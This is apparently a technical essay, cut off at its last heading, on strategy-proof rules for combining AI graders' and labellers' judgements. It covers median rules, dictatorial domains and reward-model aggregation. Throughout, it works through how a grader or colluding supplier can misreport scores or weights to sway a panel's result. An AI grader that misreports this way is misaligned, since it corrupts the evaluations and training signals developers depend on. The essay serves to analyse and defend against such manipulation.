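The order in which we add outcomes doesn't matter. Suppose we get stuck, but another order starting from the same pair would have worked. The first outcome in that order that is missing from our list is connected to two earlier outcomes. Both are already on our list, so we could have added the missing outcome and weren't stuck after all. We therefore need at most one attempt for each starting pair, or 45 attempts for ten outcomes.

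If the domain contains all six rankings of x, y and z, each pair of outcomes fills the top two places in both orders. The graph is then a triangle, so any starting pair works and the domain is linked.

The four single-peaked rankings xyz, yxz, yzx and zyx connect the outcomes in a chain from x to y to z. Whichever connected pair we start from, the remaining outcome is connected to only one of the two, so we can't add it to the list. With more outcomes on the line, the chain is longer, because single-peaked rankings connect only neighbouring outcomes.

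The rankings xyzw, yxzw, xzyw, zxyw, yzxw, zyxw, xwyz, wxyz, ywxz and wyxz form a smallest linked domain on four outcomes. Outcomes x and y are connected to each other, and z and w are each connected to both x and y, so x, y, z, w is a linking order. All ten rankings have x or y in the top two. Learning that this holds for every grader rules out only the four rankings with z and w in the top two, so it shows less agreement than a designer may think. The other 20 rankings include these ten, and adding rankings to a linked domain leaves it linked, so any strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity must still be dictatorial.

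### Narrow preferences that still force a dictatorship

Suppose a panel chooses which of three examples to add to a training set, and each grader judges each example on its own merits. A separate majority vote on each example is then strategy-proof. Now suppose the panel must add at least one example. Aswal and colleagues proved that if even one combination of examples is unavailable, every strategy-proof rule that can select all the others is dictatorial. A grader that dislikes all three examples would have ranked the empty set first. Without that option, its ranking can start with any two of the one-example sets, in either order. So the three one-example sets are all connected to one another and form the triangle that a linking order needs. A limit on how many examples the panel may choose has the same effect.

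So the check has to use the outcomes that the panel can select. Adding a sensible-looking constraint late in the design may turn a domain with good rules into a dictatorial one, even if the graders stay the same.

Shortlists of a fixed size have a similar problem. Suppose a panel picks two of five responses, and each grader compares pairs by their better member first, then by the other. The ten possible pairs can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, but only 120 of those rankings are open to the graders, one for each ranking of the five responses. These 120 rankings still form a linked domain. Ianovski and Wilson (2016), in *Manipulability of Consular Election Rules*, report a more general result by Özyurt and Sanver, who found that every reasonable way of turning a ranking of candidates into a ranking of committees gives a linked domain.

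Preferences based on distance can also fail to be narrow enough. Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025), in *Discrete Budget Aggregation*, study voters who divide a budget of whole units among several uses, such as the hours of a workshop. Each voter has an ideal division and prefers divisions closer to it, where distance is the sum of the differences over all uses. Truthful rules without a dictator exist if voters can name only whole units. But if voters can name fractions and there are three or more uses, any truthful rule that can reach every whole-unit division is dictatorial.

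Suppose a single unit must go to x, y or z. A voter whose ideal is 0.5 for x, 0.3 for y and 0.2 for z ranks them x > y > z, and other fractions produce the other five rankings. A voter whose ideal must be in whole units wants the unit to go to one use and is indifferent between the other two. A finer scale for graders' ideals can therefore make the range of possible preferences too broad, if the graders really have the preferences it lets them express.

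### Domains that are not linked can still be dictatorial

A domain that fails the linking check may still have no rule without a dictator. In both the separable and the circular domains in the first table, w is connected to x, x to y, y to z and z to w. This graph is a ring without triangles, so neither domain is linked, yet only the separable one has a rule without a dictator. The two domains' rankings differ only in third and fourth place, which don't affect the graph.

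In a circular domain, which Sato defined in 2010, the outcomes are arranged in a circle and each comes first in at least two rankings. One ranking puts the next outcome on the circle second and the previous one last, and another swaps those two. With m outcomes, a circular domain therefore has at least 2m rankings, or 8 when m is 4. Pramanik gives 2m as the size of the smallest dictatorial domain, and *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* uses an eight-ranking circular domain as an example.

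Pramanik also gives a dictatorial domain of eight rankings: xywz, xzwy, yxwz, yzwx, zxyw, zyxw, wxyz and wyxz. Outcome w is never second, so it has no connections. To detect dictatorial domains like this one, he weakens the idea of a connection. Two outcomes a and b are weakly connected if there is a set of other outcomes such that, among the rankings that start with a, one has exactly this set between a and b and another has the whole set below b. The same must hold with a and b exchanged. An ordinary connection is the case in which the set is empty. In the example, w and x are weakly connected through y. With w first, y is between w and x in wyxz and below x in wxyz. With x first, y is between x and w in xywz and below w in xzwy.

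Pramanik proved that a domain is dictatorial if it has a linking order that uses weak connections. Yang's procedure can also run this test if the graph is drawn with weak connections. Pramanik's test should replace the original check where possible, because it detects every linked domain and some others.

*Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* gives a different kind of test, based on moving between rankings in a domain by swapping two neighbouring outcomes at a time. A domain is connected with distinct neighbours if it meets two conditions. First, such swaps can turn any ranking in the domain into any other without leaving the domain. Second, from any starting ranking, at least two other outcomes can each be brought to the top by making swaps that keep the top outcome in place, if needed, and then one swap that replaces it. Every domain that meets both conditions is dictatorial.

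This result applies to a mixture that could easily occur on a panel. Suppose each grader either has a favourite response length and likes others less the further they are from it, or has a least favourite length and likes others more the further they are from it. With four lengths, these two types allow 14 of the 24 rankings. The graph is a ring, because the second type connects the shortest response with the longest, so the domain is not linked. However, it is connected with distinct neighbours and therefore dictatorial. The circular domain in the first table fails the distinct-neighbours test because no two of its rankings are adjacent. A designer has to try several tests, and a domain that meets none of their conditions for dictatorship may still be dictatorial, since nobody has found a condition that identifies every dictatorial domain.

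### Unique seconds and nearly dictatorial rules

A domain is not dictatorial if it has the *unique seconds* property, which means that for some outcome x, the same outcome y is second in every ranking that starts with x. Aswal and colleagues showed that every such domain has a strategy-proof, unanimous rule without a dictator.

Under this rule, A's first choice wins unless it is x. If A puts x first, B chooses between x and y. B can't gain by misreporting, because it gets whichever of the two it prefers. A gets its first choice unless that is x and B prefers y, in which case A gets its second. A can't do better in that case, because x can win only if A puts it first and B chooses it over y.

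This explains why a dictatorial domain needs at least 2m rankings if each of the m outcomes comes first in at least one. An outcome that comes first in only one ranking has a unique second. It also explains why, with three outcomes, only the full set of six rankings is dictatorial. If we remove zyx, for example, x is second in every remaining ranking that starts with z.

But the rule is hardly an improvement on a dictator. If we remove wyxz from the smallest linked domain given earlier, w has x as its unique second, and the domain is no longer dictatorial. However, B can only choose between w and x, and only when A puts w first. A still always gets its first or second choice, even if it has a stake in the outcome. Before relying on a "non-dictatorial" domain, a designer needs to know which rules it permits.

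### What non-dictatorial domains allow

*A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2022) answers this question for one class of domains. In each of these domains, some pairs of outcomes can trade the top two places while the rest of the ranking stays fixed, and a chain of such pairs joins any two outcomes. The domain must also contain two exactly opposite rankings and satisfy a technical condition on the ends of the chains. A domain in this class has a rule without a dictator exactly when it has the unique seconds property.

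Chatterji and Zeng then divide the non-dictatorial domains into two types. They look for rules that depend only on the graders' favourites and treat all graders alike. Such rules exist if preferences are *semi-single-peaked*, a looser version of single-peaked. One outcome serves as a threshold. Each outcome on the path from a grader's favourite to the threshold must rank lower than the one before it. An outcome off this path only has to rank below the nearest outcome on it.

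Suppose responses can have 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, and 300 is the threshold. A grader that favours 100 words must rank 100 above 200 and 200 above 300, but it may rank 400 and 500 in either order below 300. If its preferences were single-peaked, it would have to rank 400 above 500. The panel can use a *projection rule*, which selects 300 words if the favourites lie on both sides of 300, and otherwise the favourite closest to 300. If this grader favours 100 words and another favours 500, the panel selects 300. If the first grader instead named a favourite above 300, the panel would select a length that the grader ranks below 300.

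Chatterji and Zeng call the other type *semi-hybrid*. It has two thresholds, say 200 and 400 words, and graders may rank 200, 300 and 400 in any order. Outside this middle zone, preferences must still partly follow the line. For example, a grader whose favourite is in the middle zone must rank 200 above 100 and 400 above 500. With two graders, any strategy-proof rule that depends only on their favourites makes one grader a dictator within the middle zone. If most disputes are between lengths in that zone, that grader decides most of them, even though the domain as a whole counts as non-dictatorial.

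### Estimating the domain of real graders

All these checks start from a list of possible rankings, which we have to estimate for AI graders. The obvious way is to have each grader rank responses to many prompts and record the rankings that appear. Because responses differ from prompt to prompt, the outcomes need labels that keep their meaning, such as "shortest" and "longest" or the names of the policies that produced them. If we label responses by the order in which a model generated them, even a grader that cares only about length will appear to hold every ranking. The rankings should also come from a setting where they have no consequences for the grader, like the baseline that Zhou and colleagues used for stated confidence. Otherwise the sample may record strategic reports instead of preferences.

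A sample can prove that a domain is dictatorial, because a linked domain stays linked when more rankings are added. It can't prove the opposite, because the missing rankings might link the domain. Suppose a first sample contains only the eight single-peaked rankings in the first table, a domain with good rules. Later prompts add four rankings, which start w, y; y, w; x, z; and z, x. The domain is now linked, so only a dictatorial rule is strategy-proof, even though half of the 24 possible rankings have never appeared.

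Even a large sample can miss rare rankings. If a ranking is absent from N independent samples, we can be 95% confident that its true frequency is below about 3/N. After 3,000 samples, a missing ranking could still occur once in a thousand judgements, or 300 times in a training run with 300,000 judgements. This bound holds only for prompts like those in the sample. Strategy-proofness must hold for every ranking that a grader could have, however rare, though the harm from a rare exception depends on the rule and on what the grader can gain. Under a median rule, a single ranking outside the expected set can create an incentive to misreport.

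Random variation makes the estimate harder to interpret. A language model may rank the same responses differently if it grades them twice, so an odd ranking may come from sampling rather than a stable preference. Repeating the prompt helps to distinguish the two. But a designer who discards every odd ranking as noise will make the domain look safer than the evidence warrants.

The theorems also assume that all graders share one domain and that their rankings can occur in any combination. If the graders' domains differ, a designer can pool them. A rule that is strategy-proof on the pooled domain is still strategy-proof when each grader can hold only some of its rankings. But the designer cannot conclude from a linked pooled domain that a dictator is necessary unless each grader could hold every ranking that the linking order uses. Restrictions on which rankings can occur together need a separate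 analysis.

The sample describes the graders only as they were when it was taken. Retraining, a new prompt or a new supplier can add rankings, so the designer has to repeat the check after each change. If a supplier has a stake in the decision and chooses the grader, the relevant domain is the set of rankings the supplier could want, not those sampled from the current model, because the supplier can replace the model when its interests change. Accepting only reports from an approved list of rankings does not help, because a grader whose true ranking is not on the list has to misreport, and it will choose the permitted report that serves it best.

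A restriction on a grader's preferences is easier to trust if it follows from how the grader computes its scores. If a reward model deducts a point for every word a response is above or below a target length, its rankings are single-peaked in length on any prompt, apart from ties, as long as the formula stays the same. A language model prompted to prefer concise answers might break this pattern on a new prompt, even if its first few thousand rankings all fit it.

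## Choosing by the median when outcomes can be ordered

If the outcomes lie on a line and every grader's preferences are single-peaked, a panel can have each grader report its favourite outcome and select the median report. This rule is strategy-proof and treats all graders alike.

The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948 for votes on numerical quantities, such as a tax rate. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives a simple test for them. A ranking is single-peaked on a given line if no outcome ranks below both an outcome to its left and an outcome to its right. Comparing each outcome between the ends with its two neighbours is enough, so a ranking of ten outcomes needs only eight checks. A designer who doesn't know the line can still look at which outcomes come last. Only the two ends of a line can come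 last in a single-peaked ranking, so if three different outcomes each come last in some ranking, no line fits all the rankings.

### Why the median is strategy-proof

An exercise in Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences in AI, has five voters whose favourites are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, so the median is 5. Suppose the voters are graders and the one whose favourite is 4 misreports. Any report up to 5 leaves the median at 5, so the grader can't pull it down towards 4. A report of 6 raises the median to 6, and a report of 8 raises it to 7, both further from 4.

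The same argument works for any odd number of graders. If a grader whose favourite is below the median misreports, the median either stays the same or rises, and the grader ranks every higher outcome as worse. If its favourite is above the median, misreporting can only leave the median unchanged or lower it, which is again no improvement. A grader whose favourite is the median already gets its favourite outcome. The argument doesn't depend on how steeply a grader's preference falls on either side of its favourite, so a grader may rate a response that is too long as far worse than one that is too short.

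The median favourite also beats every other outcome in a majority vote. A majority of graders have favourites at or above the median, and they all prefer it to any lower outcome. The same reasoning applies to higher outcomes, with the graders at or below the median as the majority.

In the running example, the responses are ordered from the terse x through y to the long z. A's favourite is x, while B and C both favour y, so the median is y. B and C get what they want, and A can't change the result because the median is y whatever A reports. A drawback is that the rule ignores how strongly A prefers x.

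### Moulin's fixed votes

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin characterised all the strategy-proof rules of this kind. The designer adds fixed votes, which Moulin called phantom voters, to the graders' reports and takes the median of them all. Elkind and colleagues state the theorem for n graders whose preferences are single-peaked on a known line. Suppose a rule treats all graders alike and never selects an outcome when another would be better for some grader and worse for none. Then it is strategy-proof if and only if it selects the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed votes. Without the condition about better outcomes, the rule uses n + 1 fixed votes, and the two extra votes can set a floor and a ceiling for the result.

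Moulin assumed that the rule looks only at favourites, but later work showed that this follows from strategy-proofness if every outcome can win.

To see where the fixed votes come from, suppose a rule selects w and one grader reports a favourite r that is below w. Replacing r with the lowest outcome can't change the result. If the result fell, a grader with favourite r could prefer the new result and so gain by misreporting. If it rose, a grader whose favourite is the lowest outcome would gain by reporting r. Similarly, we can replace any report above w with the highest outcome without changing the result. So if nobody reports w, the rule must also select w when some number k of the graders report the highest outcome and the rest report the lowest. When the rule treats graders alike, the result of these extreme reports depends only on k, and the results for k = 0, 1, …, n are the n + 1 fixed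 votes.

With three graders there are two fixed votes to choose:

| Fixed votes | Result |
|---|---|
| Both at the lowest outcome | The lowest report |
| One at each end | The median report |
| Both at the highest outcome | The highest report |
| Both at some outcome t | t if there are reports on both sides of it, otherwise the report closest to t |
| At one third and two thirds of a numerical scale | A value that approximates the mean |

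A designer who thinks that missing a dangerous output is worse than raising a false alarm can therefore put both votes at the highest severity level, so that any one grader can raise the alarm. Putting both votes at t makes t the default, and the panel's result differs from t only if all the graders want to move it in the same direction.

The last row is useful when the plain median is too crude. If three graders report 0, 100 and 100, the plain median is 100, but adding fixed votes at 33.3 and 66.7 makes the result 66.7, the same as the mean. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, show that evenly spaced fixed votes give the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional, meaning that when all reports are at the ends of the scale, the result matches the share of reports at each end. They also show that this rule maximises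 expected welfare among strategy-proof rules when every favourite is equally likely and welfare depends on squared distance from the favourites.

### Setting a quota for each grade

Jennings and colleagues describe the same rules in a way that may be easier for a designer to use. Each grade has a quota, and the panel selects the highest grade whose quota is met by the number of graders who gave that grade or a higher one. Suppose three graders rate the severity of a fault as none, low, medium, high or critical.

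| Severity | Graders that must report this level or higher |
|---|---|
| Low | 1 |
| Medium | 2 |
| High | 2 |
| Critical | 3 |

If one grader reports "critical" and the other two report "none", the result is "low". If two report "critical" and one reports "none", the result is "high". These two results are the fixed votes, so the median of the three reports together with "low" and "high" always matches the table.

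The quotas must not fall as the grades rise. Suppose medium needed three graders and high needed one. With reports of medium, medium and none, the result would be low. A grader that ranks medium first but prefers high to low would then gain by reporting high.

A designer may also want to give graders unequal power, for example because one of them is a specialised safety classifier. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) describes the general form of such rules, in which each possible group of graders has its own fixed vote. One such rule takes the lower of B's and C's reports, then selects the higher of that and A's report. A can then raise the severity alone, while B and C can raise it only together. Rules of this form are still strategy-proof, but the number of fixed votes doubles with each additional grader.

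### Joint misreporting

On a line, a group of graders also can't coordinate their misreports so that every member gains. If a group pushes the median up, at least one member must have moved its report from at or below the old median to above it. That member's true favourite was at or below the old median, so it prefers the old result. The same argument applies if the group pushes the median down. According to Elkind and colleagues, Moulin proved that every strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences on a known line prevents this kind of group manipulation.

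The protection assumes that each grader cares only about its own result. If one supplier provides two of three graders and trains them on a shared reward, one of them may accept a worse result because the other gains more. The supplier can also build both graders to favour the same outcome, which then always wins under the plain median. Neither grader has to misreport, so a strategy-proof rule can't prevent this. A designer has to limit how many graders each supplier can enter.

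### Median favourites and median scores

It is easy to confuse the median favourite with a different rule that takes the median score of each response and selects the response with the highest one. In the running example, the two rules disagree:

| Reports | Median for x | Median for y | Median for z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 7 | 6 | 2 | x |
| B gives x a 0 instead of a 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 | y |
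| C gives y an 8 instead of a 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 | y |

B and C both prefer y, and either can make it win by misreporting. B doesn't need to exaggerate as much as under the mean, because scoring x just below 6 is enough, whereas before B had to go below 5.

The median limits how far B can move x's score. Even by giving a 0, B can't push it below 5, the score that C gave. But a limited change is enough to alter the result of a close contest. The proof that the median is strategy-proof assumes that B wants x's median score to be as close as possible to 7, but B instead wants it to fall below y's.

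### When a median grade is safe

Taking the median of scores is strategy-proof if the outcome is the grade itself and each grader prefers a result closer to its honest score. Suppose three graders' honest scores for a response are 5, 7 and 9, so the median is 7. The first grader can't lower the result by changing its score, and the third can't raise it. Under the mean, the first grader could lower the result from 7 to 5.3 by reporting 0.

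*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in legal consultations, uses a median in this way. Three AI judges apply a rubric, and the median of their scores is the final score. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the final score is 1, whereas the mean would be 0.67, which no judge gave. The developers compared the two methods on 168,383 sets of three scores and found that the choice of method affected the results. They used the median to limit the effect of an unusually strict or lenient judge, and nothing suggests that their judges had a stake in the scores.

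If a judge comes from the same company as the model under test, *DLawBench* excludes it and averages the other two scores. Averaging would give those judges an incentive to misreport if they preferred results closer to their honest scores. If the honest scores are 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7, but the first judge could lower it to 0.6 by reporting 0.4. Taking the median of the two scores and a fixed third score would be strategy-proof.

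The median can be less accurate than the mean. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared ways of turning the probabilities that a judge assigns to different scores into a single number. With GPT-4o as the judge, the mean identified the better response in 87.4% of cases on the RewardBench test, and the median in 85.0%. These figures reflect one judge's uncertainty rather than disagreement within a panel, so the difference may not be the same for a panel. On a scale of whole numbers, medians also tie more often than means.

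Taking the median no longer guarantees honest reports if graders care about something other than the final grade. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) analyses human labellers who each want the system to adopt their own report. A labeller whose honest report is far from the middle has no chance of this, so they shift their report towards the others, and in equilibrium all the reports converge on one point. AI graders' reports would probably converge in the same way if a developer rewarded the graders for matching the panel's median.

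Even when the median is strategy-proof, an honest report can still be an inaccurate assessment. If a supplier wants a response to get the highest possible grade, its preferences are single-peaked with the peak at 10, the top of the scale, and its grader honestly reports 10. That report reveals what the supplier wants but contains no information about the response. With three graders, the median limits the damage because one grader can't move the result outside the range of the other two grades.

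### How one ranking with a valley breaks the rule

Suppose a grader ranks x > z > y because it prefers terse and long responses to medium ones. The other two graders favour y and z. If the first grader honestly reports x, the median is y, the outcome it likes least. If it reports z, the median is z, so it gains by misreporting.

How much this matters depends on how well the grader can predict the other two graders' favourites, which can form nine combinations. Reporting z instead of x helps the grader in two of them, when one of the others favours y and the other favours z. It hurts in four, when exactly one of the others favours x, because an honest report would have made x win. If all nine combinations are equally likely, honest reporting is better on average. But a grader that can predict the others can limit its misreporting to the cases where it helps.

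If x > z > y is the only extra ranking, putting both fixed votes at x makes the rule strategy-proof again. The panel then selects the report closest to the terse end, so x wins whenever any grader names it, and a grader that favours x has no reason to name anything else. The other graders still have single-peaked preferences, so they can't gain by misreporting either. This is the projection rule from the previous section, with x as the threshold. Chatterji and Zeng cite a result by Bonifacio and Massó that, in most cases, the projection rule is the only one of Moulin's rules that stays strategy-proof when rankings with valleys are possible.

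However, the repair changes the decision. In the running example, A alone would make x win, although B and C prefer y. If z > x > y is also possible, then all six rankings are possible. These form a linked domain, so no choice of fixed votes can help.

### Several dimensions

Many decisions have more than one dimension. A panel might choose a response policy by length and formality, each on a scale from 1 to 5. If the graders favour (1, 5), (3, 2) and (4, 4), the panel can take the median on each scale separately and select (3, 4), a combination that no grader named.

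This rule is strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked in the multidimensional sense that Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti introduced in 1993. That condition requires a grader to prefer one combination to another if, on every scale, the first lies between the second and the grader's favourite or is level with one of them. If a grader misreports, the median on each scale either stays where it was or moves further from the grader's favourite. The honest result therefore lies between the favourite and the new result on every scale, so the grader prefers it.

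Border and Jordan, and later Barberà and his co-authors, extended Moulin's result to several dimensions. A designer can choose different fixed votes or quotas for each scale. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly uses medians for the parameters of reward models.

The condition fails when a grader's preference on one scale depends on the result on another. Suppose a panel decides by majority vote whether a response should be detailed and, separately, whether it should carry a warning. A's favourite is a detailed response with a warning, B's is a brief one without, and C's is a detailed one without. Honest votes give a detailed response without a warning. If A thinks this is dangerous and ranks it last, A can change the result to a brief response without a warning by voting against detail. Stanford makes the same point about helpfulness and harmlessness.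 A very helpful response may carry some risk, so a grader may not be able to judge the two separately.

The protection against joint misreporting also disappears. Suppose a panel votes separately on whether to add a citation, a warning and an example to a response. Each grader values two of the additions at 1 point each and the third at −3, and each dislikes a different one. Every addition gets two votes out of three, so the response includes all three, for a total value of −1 to each grader. No grader can gain by misreporting alone, but any two could vote against everything and get a plain response, which is worth 0 to each grader.

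### Combinations that are not available

Taking the median of each dimension separately can produce an impossible combination. Suppose a response has 600 words to divide among explanation, examples and caveats, and three graders favour (300, 300, 0), (300, 0, 300) and (0, 300, 300). The median for each part is 300, which adds up to 900 words. The designer could scale each part down to 200, but then a change in one part would also change the other two. A grader might then accept a worse result on one part to get a better one on another, so the proof for separate medians would no longer apply.

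Some constraints on the available outcomes don't interfere with taking medians. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) discusses panels that choose an interval, such as the range of acceptable lengths for a response. The interval's lower limit can't be above its upper limit. The medians satisfy this constraint because every grader's own lower limit is below their upper limit, so the median of the lower limits is below the median of the upper limits. If the graders favour 100–400, 200–300 and 150–500 words, the median limits are 150 and 400, and the panel selects 150–400. Block (2010) and Farfel and Conitzer (2011) proved that this rule is strategy-proof when graders prefer one interval to another if both its limits are closer to those of their favourite.

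Other constraints give one grader control over part of the decision. Chatterji and Zeng note that constraints of a kind Barberà and colleagues studied in 1997 can reduce preferences over several dimensions to *hybrid* preferences on a line. These are a stricter form of the semi-hybrid preferences described earlier, and they lead to the same dictatorship in the middle of the line.

### Ordering the graders instead

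A median rule can work without arranging the outcomes on a line if the graders' preferences are single-crossing. This means the graders can be ordered so that, for any two outcomes, all the graders that prefer one come before all the graders that prefer the other. Preferences have this structure when graders agree about the facts and differ only in how much weight they give to one consideration.

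Suppose each grader scores a response by its helpfulness minus θ times its risk, where only θ differs between graders. A full answer has helpfulness 9 and risk 6, a partial answer 5 and 3, and a safe alternative 4 and 0.

| θ | Full answer | Partial answer | Safe alternative | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 4.0 | full > partial > safe |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | full > safe > partial |
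| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | safe > full > partial |
| 2 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | safe > partial > full |

Each response comes last in at least one ranking, so these preferences aren't single-peaked on any line. But as θ rises, each pair of responses changes order only once. With an odd number of graders, the panel can sort the reported rankings by θ and select the top response in the middle ranking. The middle ranking also matches the majority preference on every pair of responses.

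Elkind and colleagues explain that this rule is strategy-proof if graders can submit only rankings that fit the ordering. Saporiti (2009) proved that fixed votes work here too, as long as each is for an outcome that comes first in at least one permitted ranking. If the designer instead fixes each grader's place in the ordering in advance, the same grader is always in the middle and is effectively a dictator.

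With ten outcomes, at most 46 different rankings can be single-crossing for a given ordering of the graders, while 512 are single-peaked on a given line. Single-crossing preferences are plausible for reward models that use the same measures of helpfulness and risk, but not for language models from different developers, which may disagree about how risky a response is.

### Which grading tasks fit

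The median rule suits refusal thresholds. Suppose a system estimates the risk of each request and refuses those above a threshold chosen by the panel. For a grader that prefers a threshold of 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 gives the wrong result for every request with a risk between 0.3 and 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 keeps those mistakes and adds more. If the grader accepts the system's risk estimates and prefers to refuse exactly the requests above its own threshold, its preferences are therefore single-peaked however the requests are distributed.

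Severity levels, target lengths and numerical grades also fit if graders care about the recorded value and consider a larger error worse. Ordered labels alone don't guarantee a fit. For example, a panel might choose between refusing, answering in part and answering in full, and a grader might rank the middle option last because a partial answer frustrates honest users and still helps dishonest ones.

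Choosing by the median is a poor fit for free-form responses, which differ in accuracy, tone, structure and much else. A panel usually has only a handful of responses to choose from, so taking the median on each quality separately would probably give a combination that none of them has. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) also shows that, in a model of random preferences, majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In a cycle, a majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and another prefers z to x. A panel with an odd number of graders and single-peaked preferences never produces a cycle, so a single cycle in such a panel's rankings shows that no ordering of the responses makes every grader's preferences single-peaked.

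Adding dimensions until the rankings fit doesn't help either. Elkind and colleagues prove that three freely chosen dimensions are enough to fit every possible set of rankings of up to 16 outcomes. A designer would then learn nothing about the graders from a good fit, and so has to choose the dimensions before looking at the rankings.

No published study seems to have measured how often AI graders' rankings are single-peaked. The closest evidence is from 2026. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found that language models' preferences can be intransitive and that several underlying orderings predict them better than one. An intransitive grader prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, so it has no favourite among the three for a median rule to use. This finding is a reason not to assume single-peaked preferences, though graders may still have them on a narrow task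 such as choosing a severity level.

A designer can run the test on a particular panel by fixing the line in advance, collecting rankings and counting those with a valley. The pass rate should be compared with that of random rankings, which often pass when there are few outcomes. On a given line, 67% of random rankings are single-peaked with three outcomes, 13% with five and about 0.01% with ten. A pass rate of 70% would therefore be little evidence of a shared line for three response lengths but strong evidence for ten. The other 30% of rankings would still have a valley, and the median would not be strategy-proof for the graders with those rankings.

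## Combining reward models that are linear in known features

A reward model is *linear* if its score for a response is a weighted sum of a fixed set of numerical features, such as length, number of citations and estimated risk. If φ is the response's list of features and θ is the grader's list of weights, the reward is θ · φ. The graders in the single-crossing example had linear rewards because they subtracted some multiple of a response's risk from its helpfulness.

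Two papers study how to combine such rewards when the labellers behind them may misreport. Both assume that all labellers use the same known features and differ only in their weights. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each labeller's weights from comparisons of responses and then train a policy. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) leave out estimation and study which rules are strategy-proof. Both papers discuss human labellers, but their theorems represent a labeller only as a list of weights, so they also cover an AI grader whose preferences are linear.

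### What linearity rules out

Linearity restricts preferences because a few weights can't produce every ranking. If length is the only feature, a grader prefers either longer or shorter responses, so only two rankings are possible. With two features, m responses have at most m(m − 1) possible rankings, because rotating the weight vector through a full circle switches the order of each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs twice. That is at most 12 of the 24 rankings of four responses, and at most 90 of the more than 3.6 million rankings of ten.

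A linear grader also never gives the single highest score to a response whose features are the average of two other responses' features. So a grader that scores medium length highest isn't linear in length. If it ranks lengths L by −(L − t)², where t is the length it scores highest, it becomes linear when we add L² as a second feature, because 2tL − L² gives the same ranking. Adding features makes the linearity assumption more realistic, but the assumption then rules out less. With as many features as responses, the weights may be able to produce any scores, and then linearity rules out nothing.

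Even with two features, linearity may not rule out any rankings. If three responses don't lie on a straight line when we plot their features, suitable weights produce all six rankings. These rankings form a linked domain, so only a dictatorial rule is unanimous and strategy-proof. Linearity therefore helps only if we also restrict which responses are available.

### Exaggerating a weight

Kleine Buening and colleagues study a setting where each labeller compares n fixed pairs of responses. If one response's reward is higher by t, the labeller picks it with probability σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so a larger gap makes that choice more likely. The labels therefore show which response the labeller prefers and roughly how strongly. A labeller misreports by answering as if it had different weights.

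The first example concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that estimates each labeller's weights and chooses the policy with the highest total reward, after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. With enough data, it maximises the total reward. Suppose response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0). Labeller 1 has weights (1, 0) and labeller 2 has weights (0, 1).

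| Labeller 1's report | Total for a | Total for b | Chosen | Labeller 1's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | 1 | 3/4 | a | 1/2 |
| (1, −1) | 1/2 | 3/4 | b | 3/4 |

Labeller 1 doesn't care about the second feature but gains by pretending to dislike it. The same misreport also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller. If labeller 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2), honest reporting makes the method choose a, which gives each labeller a reward of 1/2. If labeller 1 instead reports (1, −1), a appears to give them a reward of 0, so the method switches to b.

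One labeller can do much more damage if the responses differ on a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose response a has features (0.99, 0, 0) and response b has features (0, 0.01, 0.995). Labellers 2 and 3 have weights (1, 0, 0), so each values a at 0.99 and b at 0. Labeller 1 has weights (0, 1, 0), so it values a at 0 and b at 0.01. If labeller 1 reports (0, 0, 2), b's reported total is 1.99 and beats a's 1.98. The true total reward falls from 1.98 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove more generally that one strategic labeller can destroy almost all the welfare that the best policy would achieve.

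### What strategy-proofness can cost

Making the rule strategy-proof can also greatly reduce welfare, which Kleine Buening and colleagues measure by the labellers' average reward. They prove that for k labellers and any strategy-proof method, there are cases where the best policy's average reward is close to 1 and the method's policy falls short of it by (k − 1)/k. The loss is two thirds for three labellers and nine tenths for ten, and more data doesn't reduce it.

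The proof turns an election into a reward-learning problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so a labeller's weights can give the responses any scores. A voter's first choice gets a reward of 1, the second choice gets slightly less than 1, and the rest get almost 0. A strategy-proof learning method would then give a strategy-proof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must either have a dictator or have at most two outcomes it can select.

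Both possibilities are costly:

| Labeller | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

If A is the dictator, the panel gets x and its average is a third, although A would have lost almost nothing by accepting y. When all the labellers rank two other responses first and second, a rule that can select only two outcomes does even worse, giving everyone almost nothing.

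Choosing at random doesn't avoid the bound, because random dictatorship can miss a compromise, as in the earlier example. If k labellers have different favourites but share a second choice worth 0.99 to each, random dictatorship gives an average reward of about 1/k instead of 0.99. Gibbard's theorem on lotteries also allows rules that choose between two fixed outcomes, but if many responses could be the shared second choice, those two outcomes will rarely include it.

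Random dictatorship does reach the bound. If rewards are never negative and each of the k labellers is equally likely to be drawn, every labeller gets its favourite with probability 1/k. The expected total is therefore at least 1/k of the best possible total, which is the largest share any strategy-proof rule can guarantee.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

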